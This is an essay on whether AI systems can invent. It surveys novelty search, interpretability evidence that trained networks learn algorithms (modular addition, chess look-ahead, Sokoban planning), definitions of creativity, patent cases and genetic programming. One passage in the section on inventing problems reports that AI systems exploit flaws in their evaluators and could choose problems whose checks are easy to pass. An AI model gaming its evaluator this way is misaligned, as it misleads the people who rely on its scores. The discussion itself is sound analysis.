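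These experiments support Sutton's three steps but undercut his preference for a clear objective. Novelty search still varies, evaluates and retains, but it uses a different standard of evaluation. It also worked on neural networks, without any search through discrete programs. However, a robot leaving a maze is not an invention, and the case for larger discoveries relies more on argument and anecdote. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful information its gradient gives. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman point out that jazz and blues led to rock and roll although nobody was aiming for it. Such stories are easy to collect in hindsight, and people have reached many inventions by pursuing them directly. In an interview with Lorica (2017), *Effective mechanisms for searching the space of machine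 learning algorithms*, Stanley agrees that pursuing objectives is sometimes rational and says that the problem concerns one class of discoveries.

### Inventing the problem

If a discovery depends on first solving unrelated problems, a machine inventor will have to come up with those problems too. Robert Lange, a researcher at the Japanese company Sakana AI, calls this the "problem problem" in Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026). Lange's system, ShinkaEvolve, uses language models to rewrite programs, but people give it the problem and the evaluator.

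One of its tasks was to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Lange's team at first let the circles overlap by a tiny amount, then shrank them slightly to get a valid packing. When they ran the system on the exact problem, it took somewhat longer to find an equally good answer. Allowing the overlap was a useful intermediate step, but the system had no way to propose it. Lange wants future systems to evolve problems and solutions together, as the earlier research system POET did with simulated environments and the agents that had to cope with them. Because the exact version worked too, the example shows only that reformulating a problem can save effort, not that discovery requires it.

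Budd and Scarfe trace the disagreement to Chollet, who treats open-ended exploration as something beyond intelligence, whereas Stanley thinks it is central to it. They cite a 2024 definition from a team led by Tim Rocktäschel at Google DeepMind, under which a system is open-ended if its products are novel and learnable. Products are novel if an observer with a fixed model of the past finds later ones increasingly hard to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the history makes them easier to predict. Random noise is not learnable, and endless repetition is not novel.

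They think open-endedness also needs constraints. An inventor has to understand how an idea developed in order to extend it, and their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they found interesting. They accept that outside checks make AI systems more creative within a domain, but argue that the understanding in those checks comes from outside the system. Their argument resembles Chollet's remark that AlphaGo's intelligence belonged mostly to its programmers, and it applies to every system on Sutton's list that relies on a test somebody else designed.

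Letting the machine design the tests would answer that objection, but it carries some risk. Lange notes that solutions are often easier to generate than to verify, and that systems already exploit flaws in their evaluators to score well without discovering anything. A system that set its own problems would also need checks for them, and it could raise its score by choosing problems whose checks are easy to pass.

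## The case that gradient training already finds programs

Chollet and Sutton both think that a network fitted to given answers lacks something that invention needs. A third camp replies that fitting is itself a search and can leave a working program inside the network. If so, Chollet's contrast between curve fitting and program search is false. Zach Furman makes this case at length in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) and says that many researchers reached the idea earlier.

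### Compression and the ideal learner

Furman starts from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The ideal learner gives every possible program a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length. It then discards the programs that contradict the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. In the earlier example, x\*x is 20 symbols shorter than the other program that fits the same four pairs. With a vocabulary of five symbols, it gets 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, times as much weight as the other program, so it has far more influence on the prediction.

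This learner's total loss on any sequence of data exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on that predictor's complexity. But no computer can run the learner, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method can determine which of them will finish. Even the known approximations take exponential time.

A short program that reproduces some data is a compressed copy of it, and training a language model also compresses data. The model's loss on a token, in bits, is the space needed to store that token, so lowering the loss shortens the encoded text. However, the loss doesn't count the size of the model, and a network big enough to store every answer can reach a low loss without finding any rule. Furman's hypothesis therefore holds only if training also favours simple mechanisms.

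One piece of evidence is a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which an image classifier that did well on new photographs could also memorise random labels for its training photographs. The network could therefore have memorised the real labels too, yet it learned something more general. Furman's explanation is that training finds a simple program when the data have one. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit if training favoured simple functions without producing anything program-like inside the network.

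Furman speculates that the preference may come from neurons that never fire. A network with many of them behaves like a smaller network, and small changes to their parameters don't affect the output. On this account, many parameter settings carry out the same simple computation, and gradient descent has little slope to follow away from them. Furman concedes that nobody has yet defined what it means for continuous parameters to contain one program and not another. Furman also acknowledges in the comments that gradient descent can't practically find certain short programs, such as pseudorandom number generators, so it is at best a partial stand-in for Solomonoff's learner.

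### What counts as a program

A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected that *Deep learning as program synthesis* said little more than that programs are "fancy curves". Furman answered that the essay claims the reverse. In Furman's view, everyone agrees that searching for programs is one way of searching for functions, but it is surprising if adjusting a network's parameters produces compact mechanisms with reusable parts. The commenter then wondered who would deny this, and pointed out that "program synthesis" has been an established term for about 60 years.

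For Furman, a program is any solution that composes simple pieces, each with only a few inputs. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, uses the term more narrowly. The programs there contain symbolic primitives, often alongside neural components, and are found by combining symbolic search with gradient-based optimisation, so ordinary network training doesn't qualify.

The objection has some force. Chollet already accepts that a continuous function can embed a discrete program, so calling a network's contents a program doesn't refute him. He claims that training has almost no ability to find one. Furman's hypothesis is also hard to test on most networks, because their insides look messy. Furman argues that this mess is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since researchers who applied the methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor couldn't work out its software either.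 The caution is fair, but it allows tidy networks to support the hypothesis without allowing messy ones to count against it. The best evidence comes from the few networks whose workings researchers have managed to figure out.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest.

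The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". Nanda and colleagues examined the parameters and found that the network was adding by rotation.

The same method works for a smaller sum, 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2.

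1. Each number becomes an angle. A circle with seven positions has a step of about 51.4°, so 5 becomes A = 257.1° and 4 becomes B = 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.223, −0.975) for 5 and (−0.901, −0.434) for 4.
2. Trigonometric identities add the angles. The cosine of the sum is cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223. The sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These values belong to 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle. The full turn has dropped out, just as taking the remainder requires.
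3. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.623, 0 and 4 score −0.223, and 5 and 6 score −0.901. The highest score wins.

On a single circle with 113 positions, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, and the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The trained network widens the gap in scores by using five circles, on which adding 1 moves the angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions. Two numbers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. With this margin, a small error in a cosine doesn't change which answer scores highest, so approximate arithmetic can produce exact answers, whereas the fitted curve y = w·x² never quite reached 100.

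Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on this method by removing parts of its computation. The intact network had a test loss of 0.00000024. When they removed the sines and cosines of the five circles, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. When they instead removed everything else from the final scores, the loss fell to 70% below the intact network's.

The network memorised the training pairs in its first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotation method gradually took shape while the test loss barely moved. Test accuracy jumped only as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, favoured the rotation method because it needs smaller parameters than a memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, test accuracy never jumped. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*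 (2023) likewise describes a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. Fitting the data was therefore not enough to produce the rule. Training also needed a preference for small parameters, which played the same role as the preference for short programs in program search.

This experiment is the clearest evidence against the premise that networks can only retrieve memorized answers. The network answered almost 9,000 sums it had never seen, using a method nobody had given it. But its rule covers only 113 input symbols and one modulus, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradient descent can learn a rule for inputs of any length.

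Training doesn't always produce the same method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks learned an alternative, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method above, and others used more than one method in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies these different methods. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis from modular addition to other group operations.

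### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess has no rule as compact as the one for modular addition. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so that it went from a board to a move in one pass.

The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles, chosen from 900,000, that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

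They then made a copy of each puzzle with a small change, such as one piece added or removed, so that Leela's preferred move was different. While the network processed the original, they replaced its internal values for one square with those from the altered copy. If the square held information the network needed, the correct move would become less likely. In the tenth of 15 layers, replacing the values for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, replacing the values for the most sensitive other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

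They also cut a single connection, out of about 1.5 million, that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Finally, a simple classifier that read the network's internal values predicted the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained copy of the network.

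The puzzles were deliberately hard to solve without looking ahead, and the tests followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that even when the network looks ahead, its learned priors, or general preferences among moves, can override that look-ahead.

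How Leela's network learned matters even more for the dispute. Jenner and colleagues explain in an appendix that this version was trained by supervised learning on the results of an earlier model's tree searches. Nobody gave it a search procedure, but it had the results of a vast number of searches to imitate. The experiments are good evidence that gradient descent can build look-ahead into a network, but weak evidence that it could have done so without a discrete search to learn from.

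### Planning from rewards alone

Sokoban provides a case without that complication. In this puzzle game, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 250 million moves using only rewards. The agent had no planner and no separate model of the game to predict the effects of its moves.

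Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal values where the agent would later walk and push boxes. These plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much like bidirectional search, a standard planning method. When the agent had to wait five moves before acting, its plans improved and it solved more levels.

To test whether the plans controlled the agent, they built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the internal values along that route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random patterns.

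| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way: learned pattern | Random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way: learned pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's grids of internal values, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. Small sets of weights extend a path from square to square. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase it, which is a form of backtracking. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing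 the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing it from only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still cut the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks, so training arrives at this algorithm fairly reliably in this game. The original network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Its algorithm could also solve a 40 × 40 level, but the researchers first had to multiply the path-extending weights by 1.4.

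These results show that gradient descent can find a search algorithm without examples of search to copy. They are also consistent with Sutton's view, since the agent learned by trying moves and receiving rewards. The network's design also helped, because its internal grid matched the board and it repeated its computation several times per move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and another game, but did not settle whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

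People already knew about bidirectional search and the trigonometric identities. Interpretability research turns up familiar methods partly because a researcher can most easily confirm an algorithm by recognising it. A network might contain an unknown algorithm that, with present tools, could look like the mess in most other networks. To show that gradient descent had invented an algorithm, researchers would have to extract it and explain why it works, or use the network's output to solve a previously unsolved problem.

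## What counts as an invention

Definitions of invention differ in how much weight they give to how new the result is, how valuable it is, and who posed the problem. The choice of definition determines whether a network has invented anything when it rediscovers a familiar method, as the one that added by rotation did. It also determines whether Chollet's claim that only discrete search invents is a bold prediction or trivially true.

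### Kinds and levels of creativity

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who studied creativity in people and computers, called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to whoever has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. The addition network's method is new only in the psychological sense. Such rediscoveries are still useful evidence because a process that leads to an old idea might also lead to a new one.

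Boden also required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable. According to Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, she identified three forms of creativity:

- Combinational creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas.
- Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a conceptual space, the range of possibilities that a field's rules and conventions allow.
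- Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think what was previously inconceivable.

Proving a new theorem from Euclid's axioms is exploratory, whereas replacing his axiom about parallel lines, which led to non-Euclidean geometry, was transformational. But the distinction depends on how one describes the space. DreamCoder transformed the space of programs it could find in practice when it enlarged its library, but it was still only exploring the space of programs that its original primitives could express.

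Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a similar scale. Budd and Scarfe report that at a 2023 panel he set out three levels: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Interpolation blends known examples, as when a model trained on pictures of cats produces another cat. Extrapolation goes beyond the examples but stays within a known field, and his usual example is move 37. Invention would mean coming up with something like the game of Go itself.

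Literal extrapolation doesn't require search. The one-parameter curve in the first section gave a nearly exact answer for an input well outside its data. If that is too easy to count, the level must depend on how far and how surprisingly a result departs from the examples, and the scale measures neither.

Franceschelli and Musolesi think that agents built on language models already achieve combinational and exploratory creativity, but not transformational creativity. They accept that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics, but class this as extrapolation because the model generalised from a pattern. They attribute the limit to the way such agents choose each action from a probability model of human language. This is a weak reason, because such a model can still produce new sequences. The difficulty is making the valuable ones likely enough to appear. Franceschelli and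 Musolesi also concede that testing for transformational creativity may be impossible.

### Koza's criteria and the patent test

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, wanted a standard that outsiders could apply without studying the machine. He calls a machine's result "human-competitive" if it meets any one of eight conditions:

1. It repeats or improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
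2. It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
3. It is at least as good as a result in an archive that an internationally recognised panel of experts maintains.
4. It merits publication as a new scientific result, regardless of its mechanical origin.
5. It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time.
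6. It is at least as good as a result that counted as an achievement in its field when it first appeared.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
8. It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote.

These conditions give most weight to value, and several don't require the result to be new to the world. George and Walsh recount in *Can AI invent?* that Koza's team used genetic programming to evolve 15 electronic circuits that others had already patented. All 15 are human-competitive, though none was new to the world.

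Patent law is stricter about novelty. An invention must be absent from the "prior art", the body of existing inventions. It must also have an industrial application and not be obvious to an imaginary person with ordinary skill in the field. Non-obviousness is a more demanding version of Boden's surprise. Alan Turing answered the claim that computers originate nothing by saying that they often surprised him, but George and Walsh point out that surprise may only reflect the operator's lack of curiosity or inventiveness.

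The best-known test case is DABUS, a neural-network system built by Stephen Thaler. Thaler applied for patents around the world on a food container with a fractal surface and a warning light that flashes in a fractal rhythm, naming DABUS as the sole inventor. Almost every jurisdiction refused, mostly because they held that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023. These rulings concerned who can be named as an inventor, and none of the cases that George and Walsh reviewed tested whether DABUS had made the inventions.

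George and Walsh doubt that DABUS did so alone. Thaler gave the system a fairly small set of concepts to join, including "container", "surface" and "fractal". A human "mentor" then encouraged promising combinations and cut off the others. Someone also had to interpret output such as "food drink in fractal bottle increase surface area". George and Walsh conclude that DABUS was probably a tool, or at most a joint inventor. They add that people also have to identify promising directions for search-based systems and interpret their output, so these objections don't favor search over learning.

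In a small experiment, they also gave Jurassic, a language model with 178 billion parameters, part of Thaler's application and the start of a sentence about another invention. In the best of 25 attempts, the model described disposable gloves with a fractal gripping pattern. They found no US patent application since 1976 with both "glove" and "fractal" in its abstract or claims. The glove may therefore be new in history, and a fitted model produced it with no search beyond choosing the best attempt. But the idea is much less clearly non-obvious, since the prompt had already mentioned fractal surfaces.

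### Four cases

Chollet distinguishes invention, which requires solving a task for which the system has no ready-made skill, from automation, which applies a skill to a kind of task that someone has already mastered. Budd and Scarfe report that Chollet equates general intelligence with the ability to write new programs, as needed, for tasks that are new to the system. They also describe his grades of generalisation, from "local" (new instances of one task) through "broad" (surprises across related tasks) to "extreme" (entirely new tasks across wide domains). Automation belongs at the local end of this scale, and invention towards the extreme end.

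Four cases show how far these definitions disagree. The first is the evolved antenna that flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 spacecraft in 2006, and the second is move 37. The third is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, which needs 48 multiplications instead of the 49 in Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The fourth is a picture from a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an image step by step.

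| Definition | Evolved antenna | Move 37 | Matrix algorithm | Diffusion image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boden: new in history? | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, but trivially |
| Boden: form of creativity | Exploratory | Exploratory | Exploratory | Combinational |
| Hassabis: level | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
| Koza: human-competitive? | Yes | The match win is, the single move isn't | Yes | Only if it does well in a contest |
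| Patent test | Probably passes | Fails, with no industrial application | Passes at most as part of a practical application | Fails, as a matter for copyright |
| Chollet: new program for a new task? | Yes, if a design counts as a program | No, one move in a much-practised game | Yes | No |
| Did the machine pose the problem? | No | No | No | No |

The antenna and the algorithm do well on most rows because people can measure their value. The algorithm is hard to patent because many countries exclude mathematical methods, however creative they are.

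Whether Move 37 counts as an invention depends more on the definition. It astonished professionals, but it has no use outside Go, and AlphaGo had practised the game on an enormous scale. Budd and Scarfe cite the philosopher Marta Halina, who notes that AlphaGo couldn't play even a mild variant of Go without retraining. By Chollet's own standard of efficiency, Move 37, one of the best-known examples of discovery by search, looks more like the product of a highly trained skill.

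Almost any picture a diffusion model produces is new, down to the exact pixels, so novelty matters little without value. A picture's value depends on who judges it. In 2022 a picture made with the image generator Midjourney won the digital-art category at the Colorado State Fair, which arguably satisfies Koza's last condition. As with DABUS, a person supplied the prompts and chose the result.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled theirs and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A panel like this would judge exploratory work reasonably well but might mark down a transformational idea.

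None of the four cases meets the criterion in the last row. NASA's engineers specified what the antenna had to do, and people likewise supplied the rules of Go, the matrix problem and the prompt for the picture. Some theorists consider this decisive. According to Budd and Scarfe, the psychologist Mark Runco calls AI output "pseudo-creativity" because the machines lack intrinsic motivation and don't find their own problems. Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, raises a related objection to BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found patterns in data that already fitted the laws, after people had decided what counted as data and what was noise. These are serious limits on machine invention, but they apply to every kind of system, so they can't support Chollet's preference for search.

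An additional row defining "invention" as "a valuable new result of discrete search" would have had the verdicts yes, yes, yes and no, which match Chollet's claim perfectly. Those verdicts would be worthless as evidence, because no result of curve fitting could meet that definition. Chollet's account of intelligence as writing new programs is close to this definition if "program" means a discrete one. Furman's broad sense of "program" carries the opposite risk, because it could make network training count as program synthesis whatever the network produced.

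Judges can avoid circular reasoning by deciding whether a result is an invention before they learn how a system found it. Koza's criteria and the patent test both allow this. Chollet's claim then becomes testable, because it implies that every result that passes came from discrete search.

### The leap to a new premise

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that invention requires creating new premises. He builds on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted inferences by what they start from and what they produce. For example, the rule might be that all the beans in a bag are white, the case that certain beans come from the bag, and the result that those beans are white.

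- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result.
- Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule.
- Abduction goes from the rule and a surprising result to a case that would explain it. Zahavy also counts the invention of a new rule as abduction.

He argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction. His evidence is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

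Before general relativity, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration equals its response to gravity, as Newton's theory required. The known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy argues that a system trained to fit observations would have had almost no error left to reduce, and so no gradient pointing towards curved spacetime. Einstein could not have deduced his axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. In 1907, he imagined someone falling from a roof and realised that this person would feel no gravity. From such thought experiments he reached the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy concludes that a machine would need something similar, such as a simulated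 physical world in which it could act.

This argument also counts against Chollet. Zahavy mainly criticizes the theory that discovery consists of finding a short program that explains the data, which is close to the stated aim of symbolic descent. He suggests that a system that favored short explanations might have added a planet to Newton's theory instead of adopting a geometry that made everything more complicated at first. He applies the same criticism to AlphaEvolve, because evolutionary search works by improving a score, and Newton's theory already scored nearly perfectly.

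A search over theories could treat contradictions as errors, even when a theory fits every observation. For example, Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Zahavy accepts that this kind of conflict motivated Einstein and that an AI system could plausibly detect it. But the search would still need a source of candidate theories, so Zahavy's question about where new premises come from remains.

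"Structurally incapable" is also too strong. Zahavy writes that the puzzles in ARC-AGI demand an abductive leap because a few examples are not enough for induction. Yet o3 solved most of them. He can reply that the puzzles involve no physical simulation, but that narrows his claim from abduction in general to abduction through physical simulation.

Several respondents question whether even physics needs that route. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two of their replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum theory. Farmer argues that some abductions consist of recognising that two known structures are the same, which is possible from a diagram, without any bodily experience.

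Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. They argue that Planck was responding to a contradiction in classical theory, which predicted infinite energy at high frequencies, and that there was "no dataset to compress". But in October 1900 Planck had new measurements that didn't fit the accepted formula, and he found a better one by interpolating between the behaviour at high and low frequencies. He then looked for assumptions that would produce this formula, and in December he presented the discrete amounts of energy. Curve fitting gave him the formula, and he reached the new premise by asking what could explain it. The example supports Balani and Panda's doubt about bodily simulation but not their sharp separation of abduction from fitting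 data.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) breaks the leap into four steps and directly tests the first two, which are to abandon the usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out and then to find a correct one. Several models did both, but the experiment supplied the constraints, while Einstein had to work out his own. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit a matter of debate because laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses by Co-Scientist, Google's AI system for proposing research ideas. Those confirmations show that the hypotheses are useful, but a useful hypothesis in biology can follow from existing premises.

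### General relativity from old text

In February 2026, Hassabis proposed a more ambitious test, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

A training cut-off of 1906 would be a better test than one of 1911 for the leap that Zahavy considers decisive, the equivalence principle. Einstein published the principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would already have it in its training data. The model would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry, which Einstein did in 1912, but much of the remaining work would be the kind of derivation that Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly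 do.

Small versions of the experiment already exist. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article on these "vintage" models, reports that the model once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, usually by imitating the style of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, so success on that prompt would have been weaker evidence of invention than it seemed.

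The failure doesn't show much either. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a model with 3.3 billion parameters and training text of about 22 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 66 billion tokens for this model. A much larger model might do better, but the supply of old text is limited.

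Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult too. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930, and 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents are often misdated, and digitisation introduces further errors. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the need for old text by restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary. But a well-stated puzzle gives the model the question, and finding the question was part of Einstein's work.

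Simulated data offer a cleaner comparison. Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues gave a model the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model produced a different and incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. DreamCoder recovered Newton's law by program search. This favours Chollet's view, although DreamCoder had an easier task because it received numerical examples of the law itself.

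Even if a model trained on old text produced general relativity, the method would remain in dispute. Suppose researchers sampled a million answers from a model with a 1906 cut-off, and physicists found the equivalence principle among them. The model would have supplied the idea, but people who already knew the answer would have picked it out. To separate the two contributions, the researchers would have to report how many answers they sampled and choose among them with a test that didn't rely on knowing the theory.

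## Genetic programming and AlphaGo: what the search contributed

Dividing credit between a machine and the people involved was already difficult in 1976, when Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored mathematics by forming new concepts and looking for patterns in them. Starting from simple ideas about sets, AM arrived at numbers, then prime numbers, then Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's power to the large body of heuristics Lenat had written for choosing what to investigate and judging which discoveries were interesting.

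The representation helped too. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. Few subjects fit a programming language as well as mathematics fits Lisp, where a small edit to a program often produces another meaningful concept. For example, one program tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first elements and then applying the same test to the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison leaves a test for whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

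AM eventually stopped finding interesting things because it couldn't discover heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a successor that searched for heuristics as well as concepts. Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national war-game tournament in 1981, but Lenat had regularly culled its results and put his own share of the credit at about 60%. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it worked.

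The search's contribution is easier to judge in genetic programming, because the rules for changing programs contain no knowledge of the subject and people do most of their work before the run starts.

### One generation of genetic programming

*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* works through a case small enough to follow by hand. The aim is to find a program that matches x² + x + 1 for inputs from −1 to 1. Programs can use x, constants and the four arithmetic operations, with division altered to return 1 when the divisor is zero. The computer builds four random programs and measures each one's error as the area between its graph and the target's.

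| Random program | Error | What the computer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | 0.67 | Copies it unchanged, and also uses it as a parent |
| x\*x + 1 | 1.00 | Uses it as a parent |
| 2 + 0 | about 1.7 | Mutates it |
| x | 2.67 | Drops it |

Selection is partly random, so good programs are more likely to survive but not certain to. Mutation picks a point in a program and replaces the code there with randomly generated code. In this example, it replaces the 2 with x/x, which always equals 1, and the error falls to 1.00.

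Crossover swaps parts between two parent programs. The computer happens to pick (x + 1) in the first program and the first x in the second. After the swap, the first program is x − 0, which is worse than before. The second is (x + 1)\*x + 1, which equals x² + x + 1 and has no error, so the run stops.

The example is contrived to succeed at once. Real runs use thousands or millions of programs over many generations, and crossover typically applies to about 90% of them. But the example shows how a search can make progress without a gradient. The error measure gives x + 1 partial credit for being roughly right, and crossover can then move that useful piece into another program. If the evaluator had reported only pass or fail, all four programs would have failed, and selection would have had no basis for choosing among them.

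### Circuits and a controller

John Koza's group applied the same procedure to electronics. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, by Koza, Bennett and colleagues, each program is a set of instructions for growing a circuit from a very simple one with a few modifiable wires. Some instructions turn a wire into a component and set its value. Others split a wire or connect it to another part of the circuit.

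One task was a filter that lets through frequencies below 1,000 Hz and blocks those above 2,000 Hz. The computer simulated each circuit at 101 frequencies and added up how far the output voltage was from the ideal, counting unacceptable errors ten times as heavily as tolerable ones. The population of 640,000 was divided among 64 processors running at 80 MHz. In each generation, every processor sent copies of some of its better programs to its four neighbours so good parts could spread.

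Most of the initial random circuits were too badly formed for the simulator to analyse. By generation 32 of one run, after about 21 million candidates, the search had produced a circuit that met the specification at every frequency. It was a ladder of seven repeated sections, a design George Campbell had patented in 1917. Another run produced a more advanced layout that Wilhelm Cauer had patented in the 1930s.

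Koza and colleagues' search had to discover which circuits would do the job, but people had already worked out how to test them. SPICE, a simulator with 217,000 lines of code, evaluated every candidate by applying Kirchhoff's laws of current and voltage. Koza and colleagues stress that they supplied no significant knowledge of electrical engineering, not even these laws, but that is true only of the building blocks.

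A good evaluator can still reward something its users wouldn't have thought to suggest. In another task, the circuit had to steer a robot with a limited turning circle to its destination in the shortest time. The evolved circuit sometimes steered away from the destination first, which is the right tactic when the destination is too close to reach with a direct turn. A score based on closeness would have penalised this detour, but the score used here measured total travel time.

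Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counts 76 results that met at least one of his eight criteria. Of these, 31 involved patents, mostly existing ones, and only two were new inventions that qualified for a patent. Koza examined 12 of the rediscoveries in detail, six circuits and six lens systems, and found that ten did the patented invention's job without infringing the patent. Some used the same principle in a different arrangement, and others didn't resemble the human design at all. Such differences are to be expected when a search is given the specification but not the inventor's design.

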